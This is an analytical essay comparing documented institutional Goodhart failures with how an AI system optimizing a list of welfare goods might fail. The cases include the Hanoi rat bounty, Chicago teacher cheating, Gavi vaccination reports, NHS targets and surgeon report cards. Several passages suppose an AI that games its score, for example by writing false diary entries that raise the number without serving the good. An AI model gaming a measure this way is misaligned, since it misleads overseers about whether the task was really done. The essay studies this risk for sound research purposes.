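# Do Goodhart failures in institutions predict how AI systems will fail when they optimize lists of welfare goods?

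## What is being compared, and what would count as a prediction?

Goodhart's law says that a statistical measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the idea in 1975, in a remark about monetary policy. People have since applied it to schools that drill pupils for tests at the expense of their education, and to hospitals, police forces and universities. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the same cases as warnings, because engineers train many AI systems by rewarding whatever raises a score, which makes a measure into a target. Some proposals would now have that score measure human flourishing.

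Suppose a single trained AI system tried to promote a stated list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. Whether it would fail as schools and governments have failed depends on what caused their failures. When a principal delegates a task to an agent, some failures occur only because the agent wants something for itself, such as a bonus or less work. An AI system may not want anything like that. Other failures would happen to anyone who optimized an imperfect measure hard enough.

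### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began using monetary targets to control inflation. Each bank picked a monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the total money in the economy) that had so far moved steadily with national income, and tried to manage it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled being struck that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. He told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", and by his own account he based it on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

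The usual explanation is that people respond. In the reference-book version quoted by McIntyre (2000), financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so money can move out of the category the authorities are watching. Goodhart's later entry adds a second explanation, which is that authorities who have announced a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that the law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, though it is commonly misread as being about correlations that were accidental all along.

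Donald Campbell, a founder of program evaluation, reached a similar idea independently. According to an early printing of his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he presented a version in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. People usually cite the journal version, Campbell (1979). Campbell's law holds that the more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. One of his examples, retold in *Campbell's Law*, is a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers can raise that share by not recording a complaint until they have solved it, or by striking bargains in which suspects confess to crimes they did not commit.

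The wording of Goodhart's law that most people know came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities, she followed an essay by Keith Hoskin and restated the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Many authors now present her sentence as Goodhart's law itself, including John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.

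Her version is the easiest to remember but the least useful for forecasting, because it gives no cause. Campbell's version gives one, pressure to corrupt the indicator, but that cause requires people who feel the pressure. Applying the lesson to a machine requires knowing which cause operated in each case.

### A list is not yet a target

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only pleasure does, while desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010) gives a first-pass list of happiness, knowledge, friendship, freedom, rational activity, creative activity and being respected. Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) proposes a shorter list of achievement, friendship,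 happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

Health appears on neither list. Fletcher's also omits knowledge. He suggests that where knowledge seems good for someone, the benefit may lie in achieving an intellectual aim or exercising an intellectual virtue, so a separate entry would count it twice. "Health, knowledge and friendship" is therefore an example of the sort of list somebody might give a machine, and philosophers have not agreed on it.

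The phrase "whether or not she wants them" needs some care because, as Fletcher points out, every item on his list contains an attitude of the person concerned. Friendship consists partly of affection, so nobody can have a friendship without feeling something for the friend. But once she has one, it is good for her even if she does not also want to be the sort of person who has friends. Hours spent together and messages exchanged measure only the outward signs of friendship, so they can rise while the affection is missing.

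It also weakens the best-known objection to such theories. Heathwood imagines a man who finds intellectual work hollow and is much happier with carpentry and softball. It is hard to believe that his life would go better for him if he went through the motions of studying organic chemistry. This is a stronger objection to a list that counts bare knowledge as a good than to Fletcher's list. The comparison between institutions and AI requires only that someone give a system a list of goods and ask it to promote them, whether or not objective list theory is true.

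Giving an AI system Fletcher's list of welfare goods would settle very little. Fletcher says his theory makes no claims about the relative importance of the items. One could hold that they all contribute equally and that some amount of any one of them is enough for a good life, or that some are necessary for a good life, however much it has of the rest. He also describes his list as half a theory, since it covers what is good for people but not what is bad for them. Heathwood adds that a complete theory must explain how the value of a whole life depends on the goods in it. That seems to require a single scale on which the knowledge gained from a newspaper article might equal the freedom gained each day from a higher speed limit. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons have a correct answer.

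A philosopher can leave those questions open. A system that has to choose between actions cannot, and whoever builds it must supply a measure *m* for each good, a weight *w* for each measure, and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

*W* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ

Suppose that knowledge and friendship are each scored out of ten. If we add the scores with equal weights, a life with 10 for knowledge and 1 for friendship ranks above a life with 5 for each, by 11 to 10. If we instead score each life by its weakest good, the second life ranks higher, by 5 to 1. Both rules use the same list and the same measures, but an optimizer would push people in opposite directions under them. So even if the list is exactly right, the target could still be wrong because the scores are combined in the wrong way.

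### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a goal, *G*, and its measure, *M*, also called a proxy. A regulator, roughly the principal, cannot act on *G* directly, so it keeps the options for which *M* exceeds some threshold.

Their first category, regressional Goodhart, is **selection error**:

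*M* = *G* + noise

An option with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but lucky noise probably also raised its *M*, so its *G* turns out lower than its *M*. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, at least in this simple form, because a higher threshold still tends to bring a higher *G*, though not as high as *M*.

Extremal Goodhart, or **extremal divergence**, arises when selection moves into territory where the old relationship no longer holds:

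*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* > *a*

A wind gauge, for example, may read systematically low above the speed it was designed for, so a given reading goes with more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest. The same problem arises when someone fits a simple formula to ordinary cases, where the neglected terms are tiny, and then uses it to pick extreme cases, where those terms are large.

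In causal Goodhart the regulator intervenes on the system and in doing so cuts the connection. The starkest form is to set the measure by hand:

*M* := *m*, with *G* unchanged

A teacher who alters the grades, for example, changes the measure without teaching the pupils anything. In a milder case, training in general test-taking skill helps pupils on two different tests, and a good result on one is then weaker evidence of how they will do on the other. Most such cases belong under **misspecification**, because the target is based on a proxy that accompanies the good without producing it. The fit is imperfect because, as Manheim and Garrabrant observe, a regulator can understand the causes correctly and still disturb them, as when enough windmills are built in one place to alter the wind on which the plan relied.

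Misspecification also covers leaving a good off the list and giving the goods the wrong weights, two errors that have no separate place in their scheme. They use a single measure for simplicity and remark that several measures follow similar dynamics, but omission and weighting are obvious ways for a list of welfare goods to go wrong.

The last category, adversarial Goodhart, is **gaming**: raising a measure by means known not to serve the goal. When a regulator pays an agent according to *M*, the agent's aim changes from whatever it was before, *G*ₐ, to a mixture:

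new aim = *G*ₐ + *M*

The agent then looks for a way to change *M* that the regulator overlooked and that doesn't affect *G*. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. They also describe a version without payment, in which an agent who knows the regulator's measure acts so that the regulator's own selection serves the agent's ends. They classify Campbell's law under this version.

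Gaming is not quite the same kind of category as the others. Selection error, extremal divergence and causal interference describe how a measure separates from what it is meant to track, while gaming identifies who caused the separation. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the agent does its damage through the other mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing into extremes or tampering with causes. Even without a scheming agent, anyone who optimizes the measure in good faith can run into the same mechanisms.

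### Three things an optimizer might pursue

A learned optimizer is an AI system that training has shaped to choose actions that raise a score. Even with that training, a system with a list of goods could be pursuing the goods themselves, the measures its designers specified for them, or the score it actually receives.

In the case of friendship, the good is a relationship of mutual affection. The designers might measure it by the number of hours a week that people spend with friends, and the score might be a figure that a separate program computes from the users' diaries. A system that pursued the good would try to foster mutual affection. A system that pursued the measure would fill people's evenings with company, even if it was unwelcome, but would have no reason to falsify diary entries, because that adds no hours. For a system that pursued the score, a false entry would work as well as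 a true one if it produced the same figure.

The three systems may look identical from outside for a long time, because lonely people who start to meet friends gain the good, the hours and the diary entries together. The systems behave differently only when some available action raises one of these quantities without the others. Different fixes help with each system. A better measure of friendship improves the conduct of a system that pursues the measure, but it doesn't help with a system that can write its own diary entries.

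### The test

Institutional cases rarely come labeled with their causes. Two counterfactual questions help identify the cause: would the failure have occurred if the subordinate had cared only about the institution's goal, and would it have occurred if they had cared only about the score?

In terms of the formula for gaming, each question replaces the agent's mixed aim, *G*ₐ + *M*, with something purer. The first puts the institution's goal *G* in its place. An agent of that kind is devoted but not all-seeing, and since it usually cannot observe the goal directly, it still has to rely on the measure as evidence. The second question strikes out *G*ₐ and leaves only *M*. That agent has no salary to protect, no dislike of effort and no grudge. It just wants the number to go up. (Where the specified measure and the received score differ, one has to put the second question separately for each.)

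| If the agent cared only about the goal | If the agent cared only about the score | What the failure needed |
|---|---|---|
| It still happens | It still happens | An imperfect measure with pressure on it, and no conflict of interest |
| It does not happen | It still happens | An agent that pursues the score in place of the goal |
| It does not happen | It does not happen | An agent with private interests beyond the score |

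A conflict of interest here means a difference between what the agent wants for itself and what the principal wants done. In the remaining combination, a devoted agent fails where an agent who only pursued the score would not. This can happen when a doctor overrides a sound measure on a bad hunch, but it is an ordinary error rather than a Goodhart failure, because the doctor was not pursuing the measure.

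The 1902 rat bounty in Hanoi, then under French rule, is a good test case. It is better documented than the cobra story because the historian Michael Vann found a file of daily rat-kill totals in the French colonial archives. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that rats had colonized the city's new sewers just as officials learned that rat fleas carry plague. Sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike, so the city offered a bounty. City hall did not want thousands of carcasses, Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, so it asked only for the tails. Reported kills rose from a few hundred a day to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. They were also farming rats in the suburban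 villages and smuggling them in from all over Tonkin, the northern part of the country.

John and colleagues write that when the program closed, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Vann does not mention this in his short summary, and the diagnosis does not depend on it.

A resident who cared only about ridding Hanoi of rats would not have bred them or released any he caught, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, because a resident who was indifferent to money and wanted only to raise the count of tails would also have farmed rats. He might have farmed more of them, since he would not have stopped when the bounty no longer covered the feed. Vann reads the episode as Vietnamese resistance to colonial rule, which may well be right as history, but someone aiming at tails would have farmed rats even without resentment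 or greed. The French gave residents that aim by offering the bounty.

The tricks also exploited different flaws in the bounty. The city's goal was fewer rats, its natural measure was rats killed, and the score it paid on was tails delivered. Cutting off tails and releasing the rats raised the score without killing any rats, so a return to whole carcasses would have stopped it. Farming would have survived that change, because a bounty on rats killed also rewards people for breeding rats to kill.

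Part of the failure may not have involved gaming. According to John and colleagues, hired catchers were already delivering fast-growing numbers of corpses before the switch to tails, while the rat population underground seemed unaffected. Honest catchers devoted to the city's health could have produced the same result if the rats bred faster than the catchers killed them. In this case the answer to the first question is yes, and the fault lies in the measure, because the number of dead rats is a poor guide to the number of living ones.

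Hanoi therefore supports more than one forecast about AI, each with its own conditions. The rat farms give reason to expect a similar failure in an AI system if the system pursues its score, can raise that score in a way that does not serve the goal, and is overseen by people who see little besides the score. If any of these conditions is missing, the case gives no reason to expect that failure. A system that pursued friendship itself would have no use for false diary entries, just as the devoted resident had no use for a rat farm. The forecast based on the rising pile of corpses requires less, only a measure that can improve while the good does not and someone who trusts that measure. Both conditions can hold even when the optimizer has good intentions.

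A case predicts an AI failure only if the conditions that produced it recur. Steele's point about Goodhart's law applies to the institutional record as well. People saw targets gamed by employees, officials and bounty hunters who had interests outside their work, and the pattern may depend on those circumstances as heavily as the monetary relationships of the 1970s depended on theirs. John and colleagues would expect it to apply more widely, since they argue that all such failures share one mechanism. Either way, a forecast with stated conditions can be tested by giving a system a score it can raise by useless means, hiding those means from its overseers, and seeing whether it uses them.

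## Which institutional failures were caused by people gaming the measure?

People who game a measure try to hide it, and the figures they produce look like success. Officials in Hanoi discovered the gaming because some of the rats had no tails. Later researchers have mostly had to infer gaming from data, and in a few cases they had enough to estimate how much occurred. The best documented of these cases concern health and safety, and knowledge as measured in schools. In some, people reported things that had not happened, while in others they did real work but shifted it to where it would count, or chose the patients most likely to do well.

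### False reports

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began to attach consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam they had until then used mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and the district could close a school on probation and dismiss or reassign its staff. From 1997 third and sixth graders who fell short in reading or mathematics had to repeat the year. Before sending in the answer sheets, school staff erased stray marks and darkened faint ones.

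Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had gone further and given pupils the right answers. They had every answer that pupils in the tested grades gave between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes. One sign of cheating is a large gain that vanishes the next year, when the pupils sit the exam with a different teacher. For each class they computed

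*S* = *r*₁² + (1 − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ is the class's rank for its gain this year, from 0 to 1, and *r*₂ is the same pupils' rank for their gain the year after. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 gets 1.71. A good teacher's pupils keep most of what they learned, so they might rank at 0.95 and then at 0.50, which gives 1.15. The other sign lies in the answers themselves, such as a block of identical answers running through many pupils' papers, or pupils who miss the easy questions and get the hard ones right.

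Suspicious answers and a strange rise and fall in scores can each appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked for both together. The two signs were only slightly related across the three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers. Among the most suspicious classes, the share with a strange rise and fall in scores increased sharply. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over the trend in the less suspicious classes to estimate that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes a year, depending on the cutoffs. This estimate is probably too low, because their method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases when they altered answer sheets themselves, correcting six answers for half of a class.

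To let them check, the district retested more than 100 classrooms in spring 2002, a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers.

| Classrooms | Gain in reading from 2001 to the first 2002 test | Gain in reading from 2001 to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

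The average class in the city had gained 14.3 points in reading. The suspected classes lost all of their gain above that average within weeks, while the classes that Jacob and Levitt had picked out as well taught kept theirs.

The more a teacher cared about scores rather than what children learned, the more answers they had reason to alter. But cheating in weak classes also rose in response to the rule that made pupils repeat a year, which had no direct effect on teachers' pay. Some of those teachers may have wanted to spare a child from repeating, an unselfish motive that would still have conflicted with the district's interests.

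Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the official figures with household surveys. In 51 countries that received the payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid $290 million, but the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), Niger and Mali reported reaching almost every child, while surveys put coverage closer to half.

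Official counts can exceed survey figures without anyone lying. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) notes that surveys give lower figures than official counts in rich and poor countries alike. Mothers forget doses, and a health worker in a mass campaign may vaccinate the same child twice and count two. The timing of the gap is better evidence of gaming. After allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all of them, Lim and colleagues found that the gap was significantly wider where Gavi was paying. A commentator at the Center objected that they had tested no other explanation. Later work at the Center supported the finding, estimating that the payments had inflated reported coverage by 5 percent across 41 African countries.

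Gavi disputed the size of the problem. According to its *Immunisation services support ISS update*, the researchers had included two countries that never received a reward and had mixed start-up grants with reward payments. Gavi's own comparison, against estimates by the World Health Organization and UNICEF, suggested that it had overpaid eight countries by $30 million to $40 million. Surveys are also an imperfect standard, because they can disagree with each other. For Pakistan in 2012, *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists one survey with coverage at 65 percent and another at 81 percent. Both sides agree that Gavi overpaid some countries, but their estimates of the amount differ by a factor of about four.

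It is also unclear who inflated the vaccination rates. Stephen Lim told the University of Washington that the cause might be poor record-keeping, or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, attribute the false rates to governments misleading donors. They also found cases where front-line staff misled governments. For example, primary schools' reported enrollment drifted away from survey estimates once schools received a grant per pupil.

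A nurse who cared only about protecting children would not record an injection she had not given, though she might count a child twice by mistake. Such mistakes inflated the figures before Gavi paid anyone, so they cannot explain why the gap widened. If she cared only about the count, she would have recorded injections she had not given, even though the $20 went to her government.

False reports are easier to detect when there is a threshold. In 2004 China gave each province a set of ceilings on accidental deaths, and exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that in every category of accident, the frequency of reported death totals dropped sharply just above the ceiling. Accidents are partly luck, so honest totals should fall just above a ceiling about as often as just below it. The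 drop suggests that somebody adjusted the count, although a province close to its limit in December could have produced the same pattern with accurate figures by stopping dangerous work until January.

English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of the ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the services. In unaltered records, the number of calls declined unevenly as response times grew longer, but altered records showed a spike at eight minutes, apparently made up of calls that had taken between eight and nine.

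Someone who cared only about preventing accidents or reaching patients would not have altered these records. An official who wanted the lowest possible death count would have hidden deaths everywhere, including in provinces well below their ceilings, and this would have left no break at the ceiling. The break that Fisman and Wang found is what we would expect if officials treated the number of deaths as pass or fail and wanted only to stay under the ceiling.

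### Real effort, moved to whatever counts

Much of the gaming in English health care did not involve false figures. From 2001 the government rated each National Health Service (NHS) trust from zero to three stars every year, which Bevan and Hood (2006) call "naming and shaming" in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, carried particular weight, and managers who missed them were more likely to lose their jobs.

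One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to Bevan and Hood, a parliamentary committee learned from the hospital's clinical incident forms that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that the true number was probably higher. The hospital may still have reported its new appointments accurately.

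One target required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. The British Medical Association found that many hospitals drafted in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Another target required hospitals to find a bed for each emergency patient within 12 hours. Some complied by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds, which is close to false reporting. There were strong allegations that ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, where a vehicle can reach more people in eight minutes. This would have improved the average but made people in rural areas wait longer.

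The two-part test gives a less clear result here than it does for false reporting. A manager who cared only about patients' health, and who knew what the delays were doing, would have kept the follow-up eye appointments. But if he saw figures only for new patients, he could have shifted the clinic's time to them in good faith, and the same people would have gone blind. The fault would then have been a target that left out follow-up care, not gaming. Bevan and Hood treat the episode as gaming but do not say what the managers knew.

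The extra staff in emergency departments are harder to explain innocently. Patients need care as much in the week after the count as during it, so a manager who cared only about patients would have had no reason to time the extra staffing to the count. If the manager cared only about star ratings, they would have done all of these things deliberately and cut any service that the ratings did not reflect.

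### Choosing easier cases

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990, and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill each surgeon's patients had been, but only using what was in their data. Several researchers then reported that the quality of bypass surgery in New York had improved dramatically, and credited the publication of the death rates.

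Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, saw that this evidence could be misleading, because a surgeon can lower the death rate among his surgical patients by choosing healthier ones. The people he turns away drop out of the figures. They therefore studied elderly patients across the United States who entered a hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little say over who belongs to that group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years.

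After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states became healthier than bypass patients elsewhere, by roughly 4 to 5 percent as measured by their use of hospitals in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. More of them had a bypass, but all of the increase was among people who had not been in a hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and the rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 percent. The evidence on deaths is weaker. One version of the analysis showed an increase of 0.82 percentage points among sicker patients, and in the other the change was not statistically significant.

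In a survey by Schneider and Epstein that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. But other surveys found little effect on decisions.

A surgeon who cared only about her patients might also have turned some away, because some may have been too frail to benefit from an operation and others may have been better off with a more skilled colleague. The report cards did improve the matching of patients to hospitals, and teaching hospitals took a larger share of the severely ill. But if good medical judgment explained the whole change, sicker patients should have had better outcomes. Their outcomes got worse, so at least part of the change came from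 surgeons acting on something other than their patients' interests.

Dranove and colleagues suggest two reasons why surgeons avoid very ill patients, and wanting the best expected rate is enough to explain only the first. A surgeon often knows things about a patient that are missing from the statisticians' data, so she can improve her adjusted rate by declining patients who are worse risks than the data show. The second reason is fear. Even if the adjustment is right on average, results vary more among very ill patients, and a run of unlucky deaths can destroy a reputation that a run of lucky survivals would barely improve. Bevan and Hood note that only about 2 percent of patients die, so a single extra death changes a surgeon's record for the year dramatically. An agent with no reputation to protect, who wanted only the best expected rate, would not have this fear.

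### What pay, careers and fear explain

In each of these cases the gaming followed the incentives. Cheating in Chicago rose after the district raised the stakes in 1996, and it rose in the classes with the most to lose. In a class one standard deviation below the average in past achievement, the two new policies increased the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1 percent, while stronger classes showed no significant change. Jacob and Levitt stress that weak incentives were enough, since the district did not actually close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years. Reported vaccination figures diverged from survey figures where money was offered. The incentive for Chinese officials was promotion, and for English managers it was keeping their jobs.

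An agent with no salary, career or fear could still game a measure, because the incentives, like the bounty in Hanoi, only made people care about a number that had meant little to them. Pupils in Chicago sat the same exam before 1996, and a teacher who already cared only about scores would have been changing answers in 1993. Private interests explain when the cheating rose and in which classes, but they explain much less about how people cheated. Teachers cheated less in classes that mixed two grades, where they would have needed two sets of correct answers, and more in classes where a larger share of the pupils counted toward official results. They cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national norm, whom a few extra correct answers could lift over it. Someone with no private interests who wanted only to raise the share of pupils above the norm with the least effort would have had reason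 to cheat in the same way.

Some kinds of gaming do need private interests, or at least a longer view than this year's score. Managers in Soviet factories knew that planners would base next year's target on this year's output, so they avoided beating the plan by much. An agent who wanted only the highest output this year would not hold back. Bevan and Hood cite evidence of the same kind of gaming in NHS cost targets in the 1990s. Fisman and Wang looked for it in China, where more deaths in one year raised the next year's ceiling on deaths, but found no sign that provinces had exaggerated deaths to raise the ceiling.

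Private interests can also restrain people. Bevan and Hood call many of those who manipulate figures "reactive gamers", who broadly share the goals of the people above them but will game a target if they have a reason and the chance. In the studies they cite, estimates of the share of NHS organizations that had gamed range from 7 to 33 percent. In Chicago, more than 90 percent of classes showed no sign of the serious kind of cheating, although their teachers faced much the same temptation. Presumably many of those teachers cared about their pupils or would have been ashamed to cheat. An agent that cared only about the score would have no greed, but it would also have no shame or affection, so these rates may well understate how often it would game. The rates can rise even among people, as Bevan and Hood think honest managers gradually learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin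 to game as well.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advises anyone who designs incentives for safety inspectors to imagine being the inspector and work out how he might manipulate his figures. The same exercise applies to an agent that optimizes only the score. Such an agent has no financial needs or moral scruples to consider, but the list of possible manipulations is nearly the same.

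### What audits and surveys achieved

Independent checks worked best against false reports. The Chicago retest separated cheating from good teaching almost perfectly, and the district used it to begin disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt thought ordinary exam security could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost, but they doubted that anything could prevent every form of gaming. They cited evidence that schools served higher-calorie lunches on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official tests.

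Surveys exposed a problem with vaccination counts that Gavi's own audits had not stopped. Malaria Matters, quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that Gavi's auditors checked official counts by following the paperwork in four health districts per country. Gavi said it had chosen to base payments on governments' own figures because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen national record-keeping without building a parallel system. After the survey comparison appeared, Gavi suspended the payments and waited for advice from a panel of outside experts. According to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS*, the panel recommended resuming the payments, using estimates that draw on several sources of data, and basing part of the reward on the proportion of children immunized. Gavi lifted the suspension for all but seven countries and said it had found no misuse of funds. By the time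 the Center for Global Development published *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* in 2014, the scheme had ended and Gavi was introducing stronger checks.

At least some of the reported increase in vaccinated children was real. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (2019) used household surveys, which the reward could not inflate, and found that Gavi's support had raised vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries, with a range of about 2 to 14.

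England had no systematic audit of the figures behind its star ratings. When auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. A separate inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases were discovered only because of outside pressure. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Bevan and Hood suspect that the central government preferred not to investigate, since ministers wanted the targets met as much as managers did. In the Soviet Union, supervisors who depended on the same figures as the factories had knowingly allowed gaming or encouraged it.

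Audits and threats of punishment also work on different agents. A teacher may stop changing answers because she fears dismissal. An agent that cared only about the score would not care about disgrace, but it would care about a retest that replaced the false score with a true one. Likewise, paying on the survey figure would have removed the benefit of reporting a false vaccination count, whatever the motive.

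Checking whether a number is accurate doesn't catch gaming that leaves it accurate. An audit of the eye hospital's new appointments would have found them in order, and the bypass surgeons' patients really had survived. In both cases, the harm was discovered because someone had data on people the measure didn't cover. The data came from clinical incident forms at the hospital and, for bypass surgery, from the records of heart attack patients, including those who never had the operation.

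## How much of the economics of delegation applies to an agent with no interests of its own?

When the English eye hospital canceled follow-up appointments to meet a target for new ones, it moved effort from unmeasured work to measured work. Economists' standard model of this behavior assumes an agent who dislikes effort and risk and can hide how hard he is trying. A trained AI system may have none of these characteristics, so the model's predictions apply to it only if they hold without those assumptions.

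### Why a fixed wage can be better than a bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills tested. In most earlier models, the agent had a single task and chose only how much of it to do, so those models could not represent the opponents' worry.

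In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and that effort has a private cost to him, *C*. It produces a benefit for the principal, *B*, but the principal sees only noisy signals of performance, *x*, and pays

wage = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *β* is a fixed amount and each *α* is the bonus rate on one signal. A bonus makes the agent's income depend partly on luck, and a principal who hires someone risk-averse has to compensate him for that. If there is only one task, the best bonus rate is

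*α* = *B*′ / (1 + *rC*″*σ*²)

where *B*′ is the benefit of a little more effort, *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, *C*″ is how fast extra effort becomes more burdensome, and *σ*² is the noise in the signal. An agent who does not mind risk (*r* = 0) should receive the whole benefit of his extra work. The noisier the measure, the smaller the bonus should be for anyone else.

A second task can overturn this advice. Suppose the agent cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them between tasks. He will spend every hour where it pays best. If the test covers only basic skills, even a small bonus for test scores gives him a reason to drop everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract has no bonus. Their example is a home-remodeling contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure, though the job is worthless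 without them. Paying him extra to finish on time would be a mistake even if he did not mind risk.

The fixed wage works because people do some work even when their pay doesn't depend on how much they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to some limit, so a teacher on a flat salary still teaches. Up to that limit, she is willing to divide her time as the school asks because she has no financial reason to prefer one part of the job to another, whereas a bonus for one part would give her a reason to favor it.

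The model fits some observed patterns of pay. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus on sales or profits. Unlike a franchisee, a salaried manager with a sales bonus would not bear the loss if he let his restaurant run down.

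Besides using weak incentives, the principal in the model can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to a second, so that a strong bonus for the first doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. She can also forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured work, which may be why offices ban personal phone calls when they cannot easily reward performance.

### Distortion as an angle

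Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterizes a performance measure by two properties. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what the principal values, and Baker expresses it as an angle. One arrow, *d*, records how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the principal's benefit. Another, *y*, records how much it adds to the measure. If the arrows point the same way, an agent paid on the measure divides his effort as the principal would like, and the wider the angle between them, the worse he divides it. For two tasks the cosine of the angle is

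cos *θ* = (*d*₁*y*₁ + *d*₂*y*₂) / (|*d*| |*y*|)

If two tasks are equally valuable but the principal can measure only one, then *d* = (1, 1) and *y* = (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

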